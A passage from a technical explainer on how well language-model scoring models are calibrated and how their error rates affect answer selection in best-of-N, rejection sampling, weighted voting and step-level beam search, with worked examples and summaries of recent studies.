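The flat model gives no basis for choosing between steps, but with either of the other two, picking a step from the higher-scoring group raises the chance that it is correct from 60% to 90%. Replacing the flat model with the sorting model therefore improves selection as well as lowering the loss. Replacing the overconfident model with the sorting model also lowers the loss, but best-of-N would still pick from the same group.

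### Which part shrinks as models grow?

Ravanbakhsh and his coauthors tested how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. They fitted a small correction to each of 45 public models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. The correction had two adjustable numbers and used only the probability the model gave its most likely next token. For example, if a model's top choices were right only 70% of the time when it gave them a probability of 0.8, the correction could lower that probability.

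On texts not used for fitting, the correction reduced the loss by less than 0.05% for every model. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole distribution over tokens, reduced it by less than 0.34%. In the Pythia family, the simple correction reduced the loss by about 0.0002 bits per byte for the smallest model and 0.0003 for the largest, while moving from the smallest model to the largest reduced it by more than half a bit per byte. On this evidence, nearly all of a larger model's gain comes from information rather than better calibration. But the test can miss errors that its corrections can't express, so it sets only a lower limit on calibration error.

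In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why so little calibration error is left. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% on that group would cut its loss there by about 0.02 nats. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn. This reasoning doesn't depend on model size, so small models should be well calibrated too, even though they miss much more information.

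### From ordinary text to verdicts on steps

The step from "lower loss on text" to "better scores for reasoning" has three weak points.

Log loss is an average over all tokens, and very few of them are verdicts on a reasoning step. Suppose one token in a million is such a verdict. If a model's verdicts went from being as good as the sorting model's to only as good as the flat model's, its average loss would rise by 0.0000002 nats, and any small improvement on other tokens would hide the change. A larger model could therefore have a lower average loss and worse verdicts, although there is no particular reason to expect this.

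Nakkiran and colleagues expect their explanation to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, because predicting a common false belief also lowers the loss.

Finally, calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. Solutions scored 0.9 may be correct 90% of the time on textbook exercises but much less often when they come from a generator that makes subtle mistakes. Pretraining on textbooks does little to correct that error, so researchers have to measure whether larger models score reasoning better.

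### The early evidence for larger models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence that larger models give more accurate probability estimates. They tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. Most of the tests used base models, which have only been through pretraining.

On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each option's letter with how often that option was right. They divided the predictions into ten equal groups and averaged the gaps between probability and frequency. This average, the expected calibration error, fell as models got larger in almost all cases. The error also depended on the question format. The models did best when they could see all the options with letters attached, and replacing the last option with "none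 of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Across individual tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

Their test of self-evaluation is closer to verifier-guided reasoning. A model answered a question, then read its own answer and chose between "True" and "False", and the probability of "True" served as a verdict-token score. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. With 20 examples they became reasonably calibrated, although the examples helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Larger models also showed a wider gap between the accuracy of answers that scored above 0.5 and the accuracy of all answers.

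Each model judged its own answers, so larger scoring models judged answers from larger generators. This probably made the test harder for them, since Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier for scoring models of every size to classify. In other cases, the setup made small models look better than they were, because their programs were almost always wrong and a scoring model could do well by rejecting everything.

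A third experiment shows how far calibration and discrimination can diverge. The researchers added a scoring head that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will get a question right. They trained the head on trivia and tested it on other subjects. The table shows results for the largest model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25.

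| Test subject | Area under the ROC curve, trivia training only | Brier score, trivia training only | Area, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the head trained only on trivia already ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. Broader training, which included arithmetic, corrected most of this error. On GSM8K, which neither training set included, the ranking was only moderately good even after broader training. Larger models generally ranked questions on unfamiliar subjects better, as measured by the area under the curve.

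### Later tests with mixed results

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many papers have found better calibration in larger models. The paper itself examined how stable confidence scores are when the wording changes. Its measures improved only mildly with model size, and the trend was often inconsistent across models and methods of getting a score.

#### Agreement between sampled answers

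Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling instead of reading a single probability. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers to Tim's problem were $34, the confidence would be 0.70. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70.

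More than 650 such experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math and factual questions. Base models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, were nearly always well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the argument from log loss. A small model's answers agree with each other less often, but at the same level of agreement, they are about as likely to be correct as a large model's.

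The finding does not contradict the multiple-choice results. Nakkiran and colleagues note that calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve with scale, but they don't see the same improvement in their own measure.

#### Entropy of generated text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied calibration over long texts. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy, meaning its average log loss on text it generates itself, equals its log loss on human text. In practice, base models' entropy rises as they generate more text, because an odd token becomes part of the context for the next one and the errors accumulate.

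The gap between entropy and log loss shrinks with size according to a power law:

calibration error ∝ (model size)^k

For Wikipedia passages and stories, k was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has only about 11% less error. For code, k was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the error. Newer model families did somewhat better than older ones, with a k of about −0.13 on text. Cao and colleagues calculate that even with a k of −0.10, cutting the error by a factor of ten would take 10 billion times as much training data.

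They explain the slow progress with a simplified model in which a text goes off course whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. More data repeats some of these tokens but also introduces new ones. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token seen only once falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. The exponent is close to zero for ordinary text, where α is close to 1. Code has an α of about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33.

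This result is consistent with the tiny gains from recalibration because Ravanbakhsh and his coauthors measured predictions that follow human text, not text written by a model. The result also matters more for generators than for most scoring models. A verdict is a single token, so errors can't accumulate unless the scoring model writes a long check first.

#### Brier scores at equal accuracy

In one test, larger models gave less accurate probability estimates. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14B). They kept only the difficult science and math questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so each model had an accuracy of 54%. On these questions, each larger model had a worse Brier score than the one before it.

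This is weak evidence against larger models. The three models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. The scores also came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, rather than from the model's own probabilities. Hager and colleagues trained the probes on easy questions, which the models answered with over 90% accuracy, so the training data contained few mistakes. When they disrupted the models during probe training to produce more uncertainty, the trend with size disappeared. The results also depend on the choice of questions. On the full set, the largest model had the best Brier score for probes that read the model's state after its answer (0.265, compared with 0.387 and 0.423), helped by its higher accuracy. But its area under the curve was the lowest of the three, at 0.683.

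#### Stated confidence

A model can also output its confidence as a number. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, prompted eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. All were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

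| Parameters | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

The largest model's calibration error was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. Calibration improved because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence, which hardly changed and had a median between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 0.60 if 30% of its answers are right and zero if 90% are, but in both cases its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

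The area under the curve improved much less, from roughly chance level to 0.655. Other families improved less consistently. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had a modest calibration error of 0.068, but its area under the curve was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Stated numbers are a crude signal, and the probability the same model assigns to a verdict token might be a better one.

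### What post-training does to calibration

Most scoring models are base models that have been trained further. This post-training can affect calibration more than model size does.

The effect depends on what the training optimizes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses by minimizing log loss, so the argument for calibration still applies. Other methods reward responses that people or programs prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses was much worse.

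Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, encourages overconfidence. Suppose $34 has a 60% chance of being the right answer to a question and $42 has a 40% chance. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong one scores none, a model that gives the two answers in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always answers $34 scores 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model to answer $34 every time. Its answers then all agree, which looks like 100% confidence, but it is still right only 60% of the time.

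Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improves reasoning but makes models far too confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes reasoning models as systematically overconfident, and concludes that they must be trained specifically for calibration because rewarding correct answers does not produce it.

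*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to have the model report a confidence with its answer and to include that number in the reward. For example, subtracting the squared gap between confidence and outcome would work. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a reported confidence of 1.0 loses 0.40 points on average, while 0.6 loses 0.24, the lowest possible. Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration change the model's parameters in conflicting ways. They get better results by training the two separately, matching the accuracy of standard reinforcement learning with much less overconfidence.

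Dividing all of a model's logits by a constant is a simpler repair that sometimes works. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that dividing by 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. For a choice between two verdicts, this changes a probability of 0.98 to 0.83. The order of the scores stays the same, so the training had distorted the scale without necessarily harming the ranking. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment cannot undo.

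### What written reasoning does to calibration

Writing out the reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought, can also make a model's confidence poorly calibrated. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that reasoned first were underconfident on math. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach $34 and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The model's confidence in $34 is only 0.60, but across many such problems, the most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems.

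Their explanation is that a model can adjust its confidence during pretraining only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but harder for a long calculation, where the answer emerges only at the end. They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Models whose answers the add-on could easily predict were also well calibrated.

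A generative verifier also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so pretraining is little reason to expect its scores to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test verifiers, however. Even with poorly calibrated scores, a verifier that writes out a check may still separate right solutions from wrong ones better than one that gives its verdict immediately.

### Which kind of accuracy grows with size?

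Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things.

| Study | What it measured | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Calibration on multiple-choice questions | Improves |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Self-evaluation with verdict tokens | Improves in almost all cases |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Loss that recalibration can recover on human text | Tiny at every size |
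| Nakkiran and colleagues | Calibration of agreement between sampled answers, base models | No trend |
| Cao and colleagues | Gap between entropy and log loss in long texts | Shrinks very slowly |
| Hager and colleagues | Brier score of probes at equal accuracy | Worsens, in three unrelated models |
| Shen | Calibration of stated confidence | Improves because accuracy rises |
| Shen | Discrimination of stated confidence | Improves modestly and unevenly |

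The most reliable improvement in larger models is that their predictions use more of the information in the context, which accounts for nearly all of their lower loss on text. For judgments of correctness, the equivalent improvement would be better discrimination, meaning a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence suggests that larger models do improve in this way, but it is weaker because most of these tests had models judge their own answers, often to short questions. Calibration depends less on size than on the training method, the question format and whether the model reasons first. Even a base model with under a billion parameters can be well calibrated, while post-training can undo the calibration of a much larger one.

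Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. Shen used 200 labeled questions to fit a correction for each model's stated confidence. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030. But it never changes which of two scores is higher, so the area under the curve stayed at 0.516, barely better than guessing.

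## How do a scoring model's errors change which answer is selected?

A scoring model can reject a correct candidate or accept an incorrect one. Under rejection sampling, a wrong rejection only means that the generator must draw another candidate, but a wrong acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. Bayes' rule converts the rates of both errors into the accuracy of the final answers.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

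Let p be the generator's accuracy on a problem, T the scoring model's true positive rate and F its false positive rate. A random candidate is correct and accepted with probability Tp, and incorrect and accepted with probability F(1 − p). The accuracy of accepted answers, A, is the correct share of all acceptances:

A = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

The denominator is the chance that a candidate passes, so rejection sampling needs 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p)) draws on average.

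Suppose that p = 0.4, so that 100 candidates include 40 correct and 60 incorrect ones. Here are two illustrative scoring models.

| Scoring model | T | F | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 57% | 1.8 |
| More accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 36 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 75% | 2.1 |

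The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

A / (1 − A) = (T / F) × p / (1 − p)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error rates affect accuracy only through the ratio T/F. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by this ratio, which is 2 for the less accurate model and 4.5 for the more accurate one. Filtering improves accuracy if T exceeds F, has no effect if they are equal, and reduces accuracy if F is higher.

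A scoring model that accepted only 9% of correct candidates and 2% of incorrect ones would also have a ratio of 4.5 and reach the same 75% accuracy, but it would need about 21 draws on average. Reducing false positives usually improves accuracy more than reducing wrong rejections, because the share of correct candidates accepted can't rise above 100%. If the less accurate model accepted every correct candidate, accuracy would rise from 57% to 63%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise accuracy to 73%.

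Accuracy also depends on the generator. On a harder problem with p = 0.1, the same two scoring models give accuracies of 18% and 33%. On an easy one with p = 0.9, they give 95% and 98%, so the better scoring model adds only about 3 percentage points.

These formulas apply to one problem at a time. For the less accurate model, accuracy averages 56% across the hard and easy problems, but the formula gives 67% for their average p of 0.5. Error rates can also vary between problems, which makes forecasts from pooled rates even less reliable.

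Iyengar tested whether using more than one verdict improves accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the system took the majority of nine verdicts from a pool of eight language models. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised accuracy by 4.8 points compared with a single verdict, while a forecast from pooled error rates had predicted a gain of 10.0 points.

Extra verdicts raise the accuracy of accepted answers only if they raise T/F, the rate at which correct answers are accepted divided by the rate at which wrong ones are. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. A majority vote only makes such answers more certain to be accepted. On 61% of the problems, nine verdicts lowered the highest accuracy that the system could reach.

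### When the number of draws is limited

More draws do not improve A, since each accepted answer has the same chance of being wrong however long the search took. They only make it more likely that some candidate passes. Iyengar gives the probability of returning a correct answer within N draws as

success = A × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that one candidate passes. If none passes, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. With p = 0.4, the two scoring models above give these results:

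| Draws allowed | Less accurate | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 46% | 55% |
| 4 | 55% | 70% |
| 8 | 57% | 75% |

With a single draw, both do worse than the generator's own 40%, because they reject some correct answers and there is no second attempt. Iyengar found the same effect on the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method picks a threshold from a small labeled sample. It used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

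Returning a random rejected candidate when nothing passes avoids this loss. In *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) study robots that choose between possible actions. They prove that with this fallback, a yes-or-no scoring model helps whenever there are at least two candidates and the model is right more than half the time. They assume the model is equally accurate on good and bad candidates, so accuracy above half makes T greater than F.

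The limit on accuracy can prevent a weak generator from matching a better one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied generators that write programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. The researchers then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker generators had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the first set. Several could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

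Iyengar reports that wrong programs from better generators are more likely to pass the tests, which is compatible with the previous finding even though it looks like the opposite. Suppose that all correct programs pass. If 5% of a generator's programs are correct and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 78% of the programs that pass are correct. If 90% of its programs are correct and 31% of its wrong programs pass, that figure rises to 97%. The second generator has higher accuracy after filtering because it makes far fewer mistakes, although a larger share of them pass.

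Stroebl and colleagues also consider cases where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, returning an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At p = 0.4, answers accepted by either of the illustrative scoring models fall below that threshold, so the system would do better to return nothing. Across a whole benchmark, the problems still unsolved after many draws tend to be hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. They found that the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free.

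### From thresholds to rankings

Each threshold corresponds to one point on the ROC curve. The slope of a straight line from the origin to that point is T/F, which together with p determines the accuracy of rejection sampling. As the threshold rises, fewer candidates pass and the point moves towards the origin. The slope of the curve at the origin therefore sets the limit on accuracy:

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

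Here m is the slope. With p = 0.4, a slope of 5 gives a limit of 77%, and a limit of 95% would require a slope of 28.5. This limit does not apply if the scoring model ranks some correct candidates above every incorrect one. Its curve then starts above the origin, and a strict enough threshold gives 100% accuracy.

Best-of-N ranks candidates instead of applying a threshold, but Dorner and colleagues prove that its accuracy on a given problem also depends only on p and the ROC curve:

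accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

The integral runs from F = 0 to F = 1, and the whole term after the first minus sign is the probability that a wrong candidate wins. Each of the N candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p. A wrong candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. If its score corresponds to the point F on the curve, each of the others scores lower with probability ψ(F).

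With two candidates, the formula reduces to

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × area under the curve

With two candidates, best-of-N selects a correct answer if both are correct, or if only one is correct and it outscores the other. At N = 2, accuracy therefore depends on the scoring model only through the area under its ROC curve, the usual measure of how well it separates correct from incorrect answers. As N grows, accuracy depends more on the top of the ranking, and it approaches the same limit as rejection sampling, provided that the ROC curve is smooth near the origin.

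Rejection sampling needs fewer draws than best-of-N to reach the same accuracy because it stops at the first accepted candidate, while best-of-N always draws N candidates. In the example, rejection sampling with the more accurate scoring model is right 75% of the time and takes 2.1 draws on average. If that model gives every accepted candidate one score and every rejected candidate a lower one, best-of-N is right 57% of the time at N = 2 and 72% at N = 5, and it approaches 75% only as N grows further.

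Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. A concave curve means that lowering the acceptance threshold never lets in a group of candidates more likely to be correct than those already above it. The comparison leaves out some practical advantages of best-of-N. All N candidates can be generated in parallel, and the amount of computation is known in advance, whereas rejection sampling works in sequence and needs a suitable threshold.

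Training a generator against a flawed scoring model may hit the same limit as filtering answers with it. Reinforcement learning can reward a generator for answers whose scores pass a threshold while penalizing it for moving away from its original behavior. Dorner and colleagues show that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal generator's answers have the same distribution as those kept by rejection sampling.

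### Why small tests do not predict large ones

Two scoring models can perform equally well with a few candidates and very differently with many. Suppose again that p = 0.4 and that each model gives only high or low scores, with ties broken at random. The lenient model gives a high score to every correct candidate and to 20% of incorrect ones. The strict model gives a high score to 58% of correct candidates and to no incorrect ones.

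| Candidates (N) | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 59% | 54% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 16 | 77% | 99% |
| 256 | 77% | 100% |

A test with N = 2 candidates would favor the lenient model, and one with N = 4 would show no difference, but by N = 256 the strict model is 23 percentage points more accurate. The area under the ROC curve is misleading for large N because it is higher for the lenient model (0.90) than for the strict one (0.79). The lenient model's ROC curve has a slope of 5 at the origin, which limits its accuracy to 77% however many candidates are added.

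Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that for any scoring model whose best-of-N accuracy levels off below 100%, there are others with almost identical results up to any chosen N whose accuracy eventually goes to zero or to 100%. If a scoring model's ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as N grows, but it can still level off or climb to 100%.

#### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on real models, using Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and scoring models. They first drew 1,000 solutions to each of a few GSM8K questions. From the scores, they estimated each ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both selection rules. The predictions closely matched simulated selection, but this mainly confirms the mathematics, because the curves and the simulations used the same solutions. On one question, several scoring models gave almost identical best-of-N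 results up to N = 3 and then diverged.

They then ran both rules on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them. Each scoring model reasoned through a solution and rated it from 0 to 10, and the score was the average of five ratings. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 draws, and the problem was counted as wrong if no solution had passed.

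On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but this advantage disappeared with more draws. The two scoring models performed equally well on GSM8K with few draws, but their performance differed noticeably as the number of draws increased. A tie between a large and a small scoring model at small N is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The test involved only one pair of scoring models and one generator, so it doesn't show how often such differences appear.

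#### When more candidates make the answer worse

If the ROC curve is not concave, best-of-N can become less accurate as N grows. For example, a scoring model might rank every correct candidate above every incorrect one, except for 1% of incorrect candidates that get the highest scores of all. Its area under the curve is 0.99. If each candidate has a 40% chance of being correct, accuracy is 85% at N = 4, peaks at about 94% at N = 9, and falls to 21% at N = 256, because most sets of 256 candidates contain at least one of the overrated ones.

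*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flaw confined to the highest scores has little effect until N, the number of sampled answers, is large enough for answers with those scores to appear. If the flaw affects the top fraction d of scores, it starts to matter when N is around 1/d. At N = 64, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

One analysis treats each score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, adding candidates keeps improving accuracy. If extreme errors are much more common, accuracy eventually falls back to the generator's own average, because the highest scores come mostly from errors. In simulations where scores correlated more closely with quality, this decline came later and was smaller, but it still occurred, so a scoring model that is better on average can still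 fail when choosing among many candidates.

In the math tests, the clearest case of a real model's scoring errors lowering accuracy came from Tulu, a scoring model that ranked 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. When Tulu was given only the solutions, accuracy peaked with 4 solutions to choose from and was 6 points lower with 256. Solutions in the top 1% of its scores were correct less often than average. When Tulu was given the problems too, accuracy did not decline significantly.

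This experiment removed information that a scoring model would normally have, so it shows what can happen but not how common it is. In a separate public collection of 32 responses per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation, but a pool of 32 can't reveal flaws that appear only in larger pools.

### When calibration matters

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a change that preserves the order never affects its choice, however much it damages calibration. Other selection rules also use the size of the scores.

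Dividing every logit by 2.5, as Kadavath and colleagues did, pulls all the scores towards 0.5. Among the ten candidate solutions to Tim's streaming problem, the overrated candidate 4 drops from 0.95 to 0.76, and candidate 3 drops from 0.85 to 0.67.

| Selection rule | Original scores | After dividing the logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $42 (candidate 4) | $42 (candidate 4) |
| Rejection sampling, threshold 0.7 | $34 (candidate 3) | $42 (candidate 4) |
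| Score-weighted voting | $34 (2.80 to 2.25) | $42 (2.42 to 2.37) |

The right answer is $34, so the transformation turns two right answers into wrong ones.

#### Fixed thresholds

In rejection sampling, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.584 is enough to undo the damage, because the system then accepts exactly the same candidates as before. A system with enough labeled examples to choose a threshold doesn't need calibrated scores.

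Calibration helps when labeled examples are scarce, because a calibrated score can be read as the probability that an answer is correct, and a threshold can be set from that. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system can reject every answer that scores below 0.8. But the scores must be calibrated on each problem. If they are calibrated only on average, rejection sampling keeps drawing answers to a hard problem until one passes, and that answer may be a wrong one that was scored too high.

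A threshold that works for one generator may also be wrong for another. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama-3.1 generators, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's for 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. The larger generator's wrong answers then passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger generator higher scores overall, and adjusting the threshold was enough to correct for that difference.

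#### Weighted votes

In score-weighted voting, the scale of the scores determines how much one high score counts against many lower ones. The result is close to a majority vote if all scores are nearly equal, and close to best-of-N if the highest score is far larger than the rest.

A scale between these extremes can work better than either. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) reports that, for two generators with 1.5 billion parameters each, weighted voting was more accurate than majority voting and best-of-N on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, when there were eight or more solutions per problem. The result supports using the size of the scores, but it doesn't show that calibrated scores make the best weights.

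#### Comparisons between problems

A system can also use scores to decide which problems need more draws or which answers a person should check. Both decisions require comparing scores from different problems. Adding 0.2 to every score on one problem would not change which answer best-of-N selects, but it could move that answer from the bottom to the top of a ranking across problems.

The reverse also happens, when scores track differences between problems well but are a poor guide for choosing between candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the responses, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing the highest-rated response achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made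 over a random one.

Ties were part of the problem, because recalibration can't separate candidates with the same score. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked better. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The test included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflate both improvement figures, but the gain suggests that GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when it hadn't rated it higher.

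## What happens when every step is scored?

Beam search can't return to a prefix it has discarded, so the risk of losing every prefix that can still lead to the right answer grows with each selection. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such prefix, the chance that one survives ten selections is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Chance of keeping a valid prefix at each selection | After 10 selections | After 30 selections |
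|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% |

An error rate that would be harmless in a single final check can therefore ruin a long search.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a version of this result in which the risk can differ from step to step. A search that keeps one prefix at a time can fail at a step because the generator proposes no valid continuation, or because an invalid one outscores every valid one. Proposing more continuations makes the first failure less likely but gives more invalid continuations a chance to get an inflated score. A weak generator makes both failures more likely. Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then fails only if that many invalid prefixes outscore every valid one.

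### Correct steps and promising prefixes

Step scores estimate either a step's correctness or the prefix's *value*, the chance that the generator reaches the right answer from there. Here are four ways to begin Tim's streaming problem, with illustrative values for a generator that solves it 40% of the time:

| Prefix | All steps correct? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim's cable package costs $60." | yes | 0.40 |
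| "The bundle costs $16." | yes | 0.90 |
| "The bundle costs $8." | no | 0.05 |
| "The bundle costs $8. No, each service costs $10, so it costs $16." | no | 0.90 |

A scoring model that judges correctness can't tell the first two prefixes apart, and it may reject the last one even though the generator has fixed its mistake. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found this problem in process reward models, whose training usually assumes that every step after the first error is wrong. A scoring model also has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and one flag is enough to reject a solution, a correct 30-step solution passes only 55% of the time.

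Lee and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models on finished solutions. Process reward models with scoring heads did better than outcome models in math, but no better across 14 subjects. The most reliable scoring model was a generative verifier that judged the whole solution. A language model had labeled the steps in the training data, and noise in those labels may explain part of the difference.

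Estimating value avoids the problem with corrected mistakes, but value depends on the generator. A prefix that a weak model would rarely complete correctly may be easy for a strong one. The training labels are also noisy. If a prefix has a true value of 0.3 and ten continuations are sampled, the share that succeed will be 0.1 or lower, or 0.5 or higher, about 30% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains a scoring model to output both a value and an estimate of how reliable that value is. The search uses both to decide when to stop and which uncertain prefix to continue.

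Because correctness and value can fail in different ways, Fadeeva and colleagues use both during the search.

### When search falls behind repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and built two scoring models from each. An outcome value model estimated the value of a partial solution, and a process reward model predicted whether the steps in that partial solution were correct. They tested on GSM8K and MATH500.

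Both methods produced the same number of complete solutions, but the search generated roughly eight times as much text because it proposed eight continuations for every prefix it kept. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution was correct. Coverage does not measure whether the system would then select a correct solution.

With one complete solution per problem, search did much better than repeated sampling, raising coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points when it used process reward models. But repeated sampling was ahead by the time there were 16 solutions per problem, and it led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with value models fell behind at only 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The table shows how much search with DeepSeekMath changed coverage, in percentage points, by difficulty level.

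| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
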